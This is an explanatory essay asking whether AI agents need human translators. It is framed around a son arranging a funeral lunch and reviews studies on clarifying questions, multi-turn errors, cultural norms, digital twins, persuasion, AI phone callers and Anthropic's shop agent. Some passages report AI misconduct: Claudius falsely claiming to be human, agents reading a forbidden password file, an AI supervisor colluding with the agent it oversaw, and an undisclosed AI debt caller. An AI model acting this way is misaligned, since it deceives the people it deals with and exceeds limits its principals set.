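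The size of that drop partly reflects the test's design. The researchers supplied tools that broke the rules, removed or blurred the rules in the instructions, and judged the agents by the original rules. But clients also leave out or blur rules they expect an agent to follow. The son, for example, won't think to write that the agent must not repeat to one uncle what he said about the other.

Agents also have to ask for missing information early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions and could question a user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, by which point an agent arranging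 a lunch may already have paid the deposit.

But an agent that asks about everything is hardly better. Pu and colleagues note that asking a question interrupts the user, adds a wait for the reply and reduces the user's trust. The son might manage to answer five questions in the week of his father's funeral, so the agent has to ask about the things where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

### Whether agents use the answers

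In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take until he has 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message. The researchers divided about 600 instructions this way, including requests for computer code, database queries and summaries, and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

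Models scored an average of 39% lower when a request was split across several messages than when it came in a single message. The change in wording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces at once as a list kept 95% of their original performance. The main problem was unreliability. The models' best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same problem more than doubled.

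The models tended to answer too early. They guessed at missing details and then built on those guesses as if the user had supplied them. In Clark and Brennan's terms, they treated their own assumptions as common ground. An experiment in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. In the same kind of arithmetic conversation, accuracy partly recovered when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies.

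The conversations were artificial, since few people reveal one fact at a time. But when the researchers split requests into fewer parts for two OpenAI models, even two parts caused the problem. The scoring was generous to the models. Laban and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper that a model got credit for its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one.

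Newer models do somewhat better. In a retest by Laban's team, described in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) covers clients who change their minds. Its simulated users added details, revised details or switched from one task to a related one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved.

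| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full request at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details twice | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises details twice | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all of these | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Details given late now do little harm on simple problems, but they still hurt web research badly. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on arithmetic problems in the 2025 experiment, whereas GPT-5.5 lost three points on problems from the same collection in the newer test. The comparison is rough, because the newer test has fewer steps and scores only the final answer. The samples are also small, with 50 to 200 tasks of each kind, so a difference of a few points means little.

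AI agents still have difficulty with arithmetic and database work when the user changes the task. Suppose the son first asks for a restaurant, then writes that his mother would rather have everyone at home, so he needs a caterer. The agent has to work out that the date, the number of guests and the quarrel between the uncles still apply, but the walking distance from the church may not. Tack and colleagues found that, after changes of task, restating the user's current wishes fully and correctly raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single complete request.

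Training also reduces this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the complete request before answering. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 45% to 72% on requests that arrived in pieces.

### Bringing the result back

When the agent has finished, the roles reverse, and the agent presents its result while the son has to show whether he accepts it. A booking confirmation alone is inadequate because it leaves out what the agent assumed.

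A better message would say that the agent has reserved a ground-floor room from one o'clock, that the kitchen stops serving at half past two, and that the agent assumed everybody would come straight from the church. Even if the son knows nothing about restaurants, he'll see at once that the burial makes this impossible. He can catch the mistake even though the agent doesn't know about the burial, because the agent has stated its assumption in words he can compare with what he knows.

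The agent also has to report what it did along the way. In one AM-Bench task, it must set a folder's access permissions. If it opens a forbidden password file to do this, it fails the rules check even if the final permissions are correct. A client who looked only at the folder would see nothing wrong. Similarly, the agent might arrange a perfect table plan through a call in which it told the restaurant about the family quarrel.

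The agent has to pick out the few assumptions that are both uncertain and important, because the son won't read a list of forty. This takes much the same judgement as choosing what to ask. Laban and colleagues also found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which then confused the models themselves. A short summary of the client's wishes can also prevent errors before the work is finished. When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers advise having the model summarise all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from that summary, according to The Decoder. The son can correct such a summary before anyone books a room.

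There is much less evidence about this half of translation. HiL-Bench, AM-Bench and the experiments by Laban and Tack score the work, mostly with automatic checks. They don't measure whether a client could have understood the result or spotted what was wrong with it.

### Whether access to records can replace questions

The agent may not need to ask much if it can read the son's email, calendar and past messages, as Aschenbrenner expects agents to do in companies. The undertaker's email probably gives the time of the burial, and an old thread about a birthday dinner may show that his mother can't manage stairs. HiL-Bench provides little evidence about this possibility, because its designers made sure the missing facts weren't in the files. Its scores may therefore underestimate a personal agent that can search years of correspondence.

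Records can also help an agent notice what it doesn't know, as they did for Opus 4.6 when it could explore the database. A thread in which one uncle declines every party the other attends might lead the agent to ask the right question, even if nobody mentions a quarrel.

But records also give an agent material for wrong guesses. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, confusing notes and tables led agents to choose the wrong definition. Claude Code skipped questions because it treated the existing code as the source of the answer. In AM-Bench, agents with unclear context used about 67,000 more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) than agents with complete instructions, but did not succeed more often. Huang and colleagues suspect that the agents used many of the extra tokens to search possible sources. An agent searching the son's mailbox might find that his father always ordered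 fish and book a fish menu, when the father ordered it only because his doctor told him to.

Access to records will probably remove many questions about dates, places and numbers. But the records won't contain preferences the son hasn't formed yet, such as whether he wants speeches. Trinh and colleagues expect that even in software development, some context will always remain "in someone's head".

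### The last job

If some wishes can come only from people, then stating them might be the last human job. Tuncdogan and Acar call this job "human feedback provider" in their Scientific American essay. They imagine AI systems that fine-tune people's lives, down to the salt in each mouthful of food. To learn what suits each person, the systems would have to run experiments with human participants. They reason that no job would remain after this one, because a computer that understood people completely could do anything a person can do.

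That argument depends on what it means to understand people. A system could understand people in general extremely well and still not know whether a particular man wants speeches at his father's funeral. It could also be able to do nearly all paid work long before it understood anyone completely.

The essay also doesn't separate stating one's own wishes from being paid to translate someone else's. The son is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, so he has to say what he wants, as any planner's client does. Better AI doesn't remove this role, but nobody earns a living from it. People who take part in experiments or rate a model's answers may well earn money, but they mostly teach the model what people tend to want, and the son must still state his own wishes.

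The son would have to pay a translator, and she would be worth the money if she noticed gaps that he and the agent both miss. The HiL-Bench scores suggest that a translator could have helped the agents of mid-2026 a great deal, at least in programming and database work. But much of what she would add is a habit of asking questions, and the Codex result shows that written instructions can supply part of that habit. Somebody has to write those instructions, but one set can serve millions of clients, so this kind of translation doesn't create one job per client.

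Local knowledge is harder to supply at scale, but a hired translator doesn't have it either. A sister or niece knows about the uncles, and she will probably help for free.

The case for a paid intermediary is stronger when more than one person has a say in the task. The widow may want sandwiches in the church hall while her son wants a restaurant, and each may hesitate to tell the other. Asking only the son won't settle what the family wants, so somebody has to talk to both of them and find a lunch they can both accept. Neither HiL-Bench nor the experiments on divided requests measure whether an agent could do that.

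## How well AI models know human experience

The funeral planner learned what mourners expect by going to funerals, whereas an AI model learned it from records of human life, mostly text. People who expect AI to need human translators think these records have gaps, because people rarely write down what is obvious to everyone around them. They conclude that a model will misjudge what people feel, expect and take for granted more often than a person would.

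Researchers have tested versions of this prediction and found that models are very good at estimating what Americans in general think but poor at estimating what a particular American thinks.

### Tacit knowledge

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor explained why computers had taken over some work but not other work. A conventional program follows rules a programmer wrote, so it can't do a job whose rules nobody can state. Autor took the point from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Autor thought tasks requiring common sense and adaptability were still immensely hard to automate. He noted that computer scientists were trying to get around the problem by building machines that infer unstated rules from human examples.

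Today's language models learn from examples, so a model may pick up a custom that no caterer could explain, if enough examples of it are on record. Polanyi's paradox is therefore no longer enough to show that a task is beyond AI, because a model may learn the task's rules from examples even if nobody has put them into instructions.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks that Polanyi's phrase "tacit knowledge" covers three things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he calls knowledge relational if people could put it into words but haven't. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do without anyone being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society. Cycling takes both somatic and collective knowledge, since a cyclist has to keep her balance and understand what drivers expect of her.

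A keyboard-and-phone task requires almost no somatic knowledge. Knowledge of the stairs and of the uncles' quarrel is relational, because the son would explain both if somebody asked. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls the relational category the key to telling the three apart, and a family shows why, since much of what puzzles outsiders is just what nobody has told them. Most of the other knowledge the planner needs is collective, including how long guests stay, whether a joke about the dead man is welcome, and what a restaurant manager means by "we'll do our best."

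Collins considered collective knowledge the one kind that machines could not acquire. Lowney (2026) writes in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins therefore argued computers would never drive to a destination in traffic. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several American cities, so the category is a poor guide to what machines can't do. Collins later wrote more favorably about AI in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), where he describes "startling improvements" in how it handles language and sees potential for it to keep up as human knowledge changes.

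People and models may come to know things differently. Collins and Thorne's *Large language models and scientific discourse* discusses how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. Scientists seldom publish their reasons for ignoring something, so a model that learns from the published literature will find little about such decisions. Similarly, plenty of articles discuss whom to invite to a funeral, but hardly any describe a family's quiet agreement not to call a particular cousin.

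Another of Collins's findings supports the opposite side. After years with gravitational-wave physicists, he concluded that a person can learn to talk competently about a field without practising it, an ability he calls interactional expertise. A 25-year-old funeral planner who has never buried a parent relies on it every day. If people can learn how mourners think by listening to them, a model trained on what mourners wrote may learn a good deal too. The comparison isn't exact, because Collins could ask the physicists questions and they could correct him, whereas a model gets most of its knowledge from text that nobody addressed to it.

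### Concepts tied to the senses

If living in a body matters, models should differ from people most on words for sensations and movements. Xu and colleagues tested this in a study first reported in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) and published in a journal in 2025. They compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 words on dimensions such as emotion, ease of picturing, sensory experience and movement. Both models matched people closely on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, but less closely on those that do.

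GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the researchers linked to GPT-4's additional training on images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, even though images don't record it. This suggests that the gap comes partly from the kind of data a model learns from, and that richer data can narrow it. Both models are now several generations old, and their successors have learned from far more images and sound. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) explores whether extra training on selected examples can also narrow the gap, without the expense of training a new model on images and sound.

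Other researchers doubt that language is such a limited source. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models can acquire human-like concepts from predicting text alone, because much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. In any case, the sensory gap matters little for the lunch, because an agent can know that people want soup on a cold day without knowing what it feels like.

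### What people in general find appropriate

Knowing what others will think of someone's behaviour is closer to the planner's job. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate an act is in a given place, on a scale from 0 to 9. The ratings covered 555 combinations of act and place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The researchers had AI models estimate the average rating for each combination, and checked whether the model or the individual participant came closer to that average.

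OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made more accurate estimates than every participant. Since participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still beat 553 of the 555. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with their estimates also rounded, beat between 96% and 99% of participants.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the models had to guess the average, while the people gave their own opinions, which include personal taste and the mood of the day. Strimling and colleagues argue that it is still meaningful because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. They concede that a better test would have people guess the average too. People would probably do better on that test, but a model that is off by only 0.68 points on average would be hard to beat by much.

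The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. People rated reading in church 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The participants were probably thinking of hymn books and prayers, whereas the model's estimate would fit reading a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema far too low, perhaps because they didn't account for it being the most polite way to talk there. When one model misjudged a situation, the others tended to err in the same direction, which is consistent with their training data having the same gaps. These errors are exceptions, though, and the evidence contradicts the claim that models know less than a typical person about ordinary American customs.

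### Other societies

The results change when models are asked about everyday norms in other societies, such as those at a funeral in Algiers. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), three members of the same research group, repeated the exercise in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 situations.

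All four models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, the differences they estimated were less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also bad at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. For the typical situation, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation.

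The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in acts that some find vulgar. This fits the idea that models miss what people find too obvious to mention. For example, travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few explain how loudly people talk at a funeral lunch.

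Asking the questions in the local language helped a little. But people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same survey in Arabic and gave different answers, and no model reproduced that difference in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no country, the models' answers were closest to the estimates the models had given for the United States in three cases out of four. An agent that doesn't know where the family comes from may therefore default to something like its estimate of American manners.

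*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds a related pattern in broader surveys of values, where models are more accurate about countries with stronger economies and more individualist cultures. Some of the evidence for a Western bias may be weaker than it looks, though, because a well-known version of the finding relies on ten survey questions in English (*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, 2026). This objection applies less to Eriksson and colleagues, who used 150 everyday situations and tried several wordings, scales and languages. However, their results can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or just fail to use it when asked for a number.

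A family in Algiers would hire a planner from Algiers, so the agent has to compete with someone who grew up with the customs, and the same model has to do so in 90 societies at once. That comparison matters more than one with people guessing the norms of foreign countries, which the study didn't test and most people would probably do badly. The claim that AI needs human help has real support here, but the help can often be written notes, which a local caterer would have to write only once. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* reports that supplying extra information with the question was the most consistent way to improve accuracy and reduce inequality between countries.

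### Predicting one particular person

A model could know the customs of every society and still not know what a particular person wants. Researchers study this problem with "digital twins", models that receive a lot of information about a real person and then predict how that person would answer new questions.

Much of this work uses data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Gui, 2025), which asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and spending. Each person took about two and a half hours to answer. AI twins built from these answers looked impressive at first. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), they were about 72% accurate, which is 88% as accurate as the people themselves were when asked the same questions again. Another team built agents from interviews and reported 83% on that relative measure for a well-known American social survey.

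For a later, harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited people from the same group back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The twins, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. In this table, accuracy measures how close the predicted answers were to the real ones, and correlation measures how well the predictions distinguished one person from another.

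| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to demographics such as age, income and religion therefore barely improved accuracy. The answers did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation stayed low. Twins built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

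Neither did Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues built to predict human choices in all kinds of psychology experiments (*Centaur*, 2024). They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on written-out data from 160 experiments, as described in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026). Centaur then predicted some participants' decisions well in data that the team had kept aside for testing. *Taming the Centaur(s)* objects to treating this success as a sign that Centaur thinks as people do. That objection wouldn't matter to a family arranging a lunch, but the quality of the twins would, and Peng and colleagues got worse twins from Centaur than from GPT. They caution that the older Llama model underneath, or the format of their questions, may be the reason.

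Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be accurate on average and know little about the person. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general lean + the person's own view of that question + noise

Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like speeches at a funeral, and the average is 50. The son answers 20. If he tends to rate everything about 5 points lower than other people, that explains 5 of the 30 points between his answer and the average. Perhaps another 20 come from a lasting dislike of speeches, and the last 5 from having sat through a bad one that week. A model that predicts 50 for everybody will often be close, because most people aren't far from the average, but it uses no information about the son and misses his answer by 30 points.

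Ahn and colleagues split the variation around the average answer into parts, using questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 39% of the variation, people's general lean 6%, and their lasting views on particular questions the remaining 55%. Models recovered about a tenth of the last part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average for everyone was slightly more accurate than using the model.

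Some of the missing information was in the questionnaires. In one dataset, the model explained about 5% of the variation around the average, while a standard statistical method that could also learn from other participants' answers to each question explained about 15%. Better models might therefore get more out of the same records, but so far they haven't, and training on human answers made two models worse at capturing people's particular views. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that low average error on personality questionnaires doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. In most of its tests, the models stayed close to what people typically answer.

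When models depart from the average, they tend to rely on stereotypes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models people's demographic details and had them answer survey questions as those people. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the models' answers. The more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. An agent with the same tendency might learn that the dead man was a retired miner and order beer and pies for his family, who don't drink alcohol.

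An agent that arranges a lunch can ask instead of guessing, but it has little reason to ask when it can easily make a guess that suits most families.

### Persuading people without knowing them

AI systems can change people's minds better than experts can, despite having little grasp of individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. The humans had strong incentives to persuade, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled persuaders.

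AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Even after they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they were still about four points behind.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

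The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It sent messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Research on tailoring messages to the individual is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one team that found tailored messages clearly more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

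So the result is little evidence of how well AI knows individuals, but it weakens the broader idea that machines can't deal with people. A tie with coached debating champions is a very strong performance, and participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. However, the persuaders and their audience were strangers who communicated only by text, and the effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations.

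Arranging a lunch also requires nearly the opposite of persuasion, because the agent has to find out what the family wants, while Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI what to argue for. Skill at persuasion could even make the result worse. If the agent guessed wrong, it might give the son good reasons to like the restaurant, and he might agree to a lunch that his mother will hate.

### What a human assistant would know

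A hired planner doesn't know the family either, so the fair comparison is between her guesses and the agent's. The twin studies don't show whose would be better. Peng and colleagues compared their twins with random answers and with less informed models, but not with a person who had read the same 500 answers.

A small experiment hints at how well AI can imitate a particular person. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several imitations of one volunteer from more than ten years of the volunteer's private messages, about 72,000 in all. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question among the imitations' replies, and ranked them by how likely each was to be real. Seven friends, who had known the volunteer for at least three years, chose the real reply more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, were more likely to choose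 an imitation.

The experiment involved only one volunteer. It also used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so a current system would probably fool the friends more often. But the strangers' result doesn't depend on how good the model was. People who knew the volunteer's education, work history and background could not recognise how that person would answer, and a planner at the start of a job knows about as much about a client. Before she has asked anything, her best guess is that the client wants what most clients want, and Ahn and colleagues' American ratings suggest that a model estimates that at least as well as she does.

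This weakens much of the case for a paid translator. Where the customs are well documented, she has little general knowledge about people that the model lacks, and she is probably not much better than the model at guessing the son's private wishes.

AI systems will probably need the son's own answers for longer than they need help with customs. Neither newer models nor longer questionnaires have made AI much better at predicting what a particular person thinks. A planner may also still be better than AI at noticing when her first guess doesn't fit. On the phone, for example, she may hear the son pause before he says his mother will manage the stairs, and ask him again.

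## Calls, negotiations and errands that involve other people

After the agent has asked the son its questions, it has to call the restaurant and deal with a manager who has his own interests and reacts to what he hears.

The manager wants to fill his upstairs room, so he may not mention that the building has no lift. He may claim that another family has asked about the same date. If the agent opens by offering £40 a head, the manager has no reason to quote the £32 he had in mind. The agent can't undo the offer by calling again, because the manager will remember it.

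Some steps are hard to undo. The restaurant may keep the deposit, and a few of the forty guests will miss the message that corrects a wrong address. Some institutions also insist on dealing with a particular person. An undertaker may discuss the burial only with the family, a bank may send a security code to the son's own phone, and a parish may want a signature before it lends its hall. A hired planner faces these rules too, but she can show a driving licence and sign in her own name.

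Good evidence about this stage is scarce, because a realistic test needs real people at the other end of the line.

### Job interviews

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons and made bookings in a lifelike voice. But Google told The New York Times in 2019 that human callers started about a quarter of the calls, and that people stepped in on about 15% of those the software started.

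Voice agents built on language models can hold much longer conversations. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one on job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, 67,056 of these were eligible for the experiment, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 randomly assigned to either a human interviewer or the AI. The other eligible applicants could choose between the two.

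The AI told applicants at the start that it was not human. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, covering the same topics with the same freedom to ask follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of the others, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. Those the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

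Recruiters gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, and leniency towards people they had not met doesn't seem to explain this. Lenient hiring should produce hires who leave sooner, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that the new hires were no less productive. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study was finished.

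The AI did well, although about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7% of the calls. Applicants found the conversation less natural but were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend. The share who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. Of those who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

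Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's main advantage was consistency. When more than a hundred recruiters conduct the same interview, their habits and bad days make the applicants' answers hard to compare. The AI covered the topics more evenly while still responding to what each person said. Consistency matters more to a firm with 70,000 applicants than to a grieving son who needs only one lunch. People at the firm still made the hiring decisions, and according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an interview the AI had conducted.

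### Debt collection

AI did much worse at getting people to pay their debts. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. Each month the lender took a random tenth of the larger debts owed by people who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of these from the second day after the due date, while an AI handled the other half for four days before human callers took over.

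On the first day of calls, the AI collected a third less than the human callers. By the fifth day after the due date, the gap was 12% of the money originally overdue. Most of the gap closed after people took over, but 0.7 percentage points remained a year later. Borrowers the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments.

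The company also left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI more or less permanently, but passed slightly larger ones to a person by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and below that limit were otherwise alike. Repayments on the debts left with the AI were 9 percentage points lower after a month and still about 5 points lower after a year.

The AI trailed partly because human callers phoned more often and, later on, sometimes called a borrower's parents or colleagues. But hardly anyone called relatives on the first day, and Choi and colleagues estimate that the timing of calls explains less than 2 points of the AI's 9-point shortfall that day.

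Promises seem to matter more. Callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay, and borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI than a person. Borrowers who promised a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI, even though human callers gave borrowers an extra day. Among borrowers who promised nothing, the difference was only 6 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

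Choi and colleagues also checked whether any bad first call does lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from a new employee paid less at first but caught up within days. The effect of a first call from the AI lasted. Choi and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because even inexperienced human callers did far better than the AI.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither shows by itself what AI can do on the phone.

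| | Job interviews | Debt collection |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Language model that adapts its questions | Scripted replies in an obviously synthetic voice |
| What the other person wants | A job | To put off paying |
| What the caller needs | Information | A costly action |
| What people still did | Made every hiring decision | Took over all but the smallest debts |
| Result for the AI | 12% more job offers | A third less money on the first day |

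The technology alone could explain much of the difference. The AI debt collector, which dates from 2021 and 2022, sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and answered from a script. It ended the call if the borrower shouted or stayed silent for a long time, and long silences occurred in 22% of calls. A single upgrade in the autumn of 2021 raised early repayments by about 3 percentage points, so a current model would presumably do much better.

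*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* provides direct evidence that AI can be good at this work. In two randomised experiments at another loan-collection firm, the AI collected 49% to 94% more than human staff when the emotion in its voice suited the situation. But it did not disclose that it was an AI, and disclosure can make AI callers less effective. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople, but their success rate fell by 80% when they announced at the start that they were machines.

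The interviewer in the Philippines also told applicants that it was an AI, and most continued with the interview. But applicants have good reason to cooperate with any interviewer, while a borrower who wants to get off the phone may use the fact that the caller is an AI as an excuse to hang up.

Shame may also affect job interviews and debt collection differently. In a study covering 11 European countries, people reacting to scripted collection calls felt less judged by an AI voice than by a person (Help Net Security, *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*). That might help an interviewer asking about a gap in someone's employment, but a borrower who feels no embarrassment has one less reason to pay. The study measured feelings, not repayments, so this explanation is a guess.

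*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) compared an AI with human agents on sales calls, using 22 criteria and judges who didn't know which was which. The AI came close to the human agents in the routine parts of the call but was worse at persuading customers and answering their objections. However, AI systems have since out-persuaded professional canvassers by text, so this weakness in persuasion was probably not permanent.

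Most of the son's errand resembles the interviews. The restaurant wants the booking, and the agent mainly needs facts about rooms, menus and opening hours. But if the burial will end late, somebody has to ask the chef for the favour of keeping the kitchen open another hour. The manager may find it easier to refuse a machine. He may also tell the agent he'll see what he can do, but feel less bound by that on the day than if he had said it to the widow's son.

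An agent could try to reduce this reluctance by explaining why an AI is calling instead of a person. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial of this idea. An agent phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company and adds a sentence of explanation for some of them.

### Simulated customers

Experiments on real customers are slow and expensive, so developers mostly test their agents on simulated ones. In τ²-bench, which the customer service company Sierra published in 2025, a language model plays the customer, who has to do part of the work. In the telecoms tasks, the customer's phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change things in the customer's account, but only the customer can turn on mobile data or restart the phone. The agent has to explain each step and find out what happened before going on to the next.

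GPT-4.1 solved about a third of the telecoms tasks when the benchmark appeared. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of them, so the tasks are now too easy to show much difference between leading models.

Talking a willing person through a series of steps is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for AI agents, at least in writing. But the simulated customer in τ²-bench has the same goal as the agent, which is to get the phone working. A high score shows that an agent could ask a helpful waiter to measure a doorway for a wheelchair. It is little evidence of how the agent would bargain with the restaurant's manager, who has a room to fill and might say that another family has asked about the date.

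### Agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real businesses, have gone furthest in letting agents deal with people over long periods. In their first experiment, reported in June 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were all Anthropic employees. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

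The next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

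Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and Cash tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and solved problems the agents got into.

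AI Digest's agents, which organised the San Francisco reading, had earlier raised about $2,000 for charity. Like the shop, they got real results but needed people's help at awkward moments.

By June 2026, Andon Labs thought the vending business was more or less solved. In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson has a company to promote, but he also said that agents do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are harder for them because these involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

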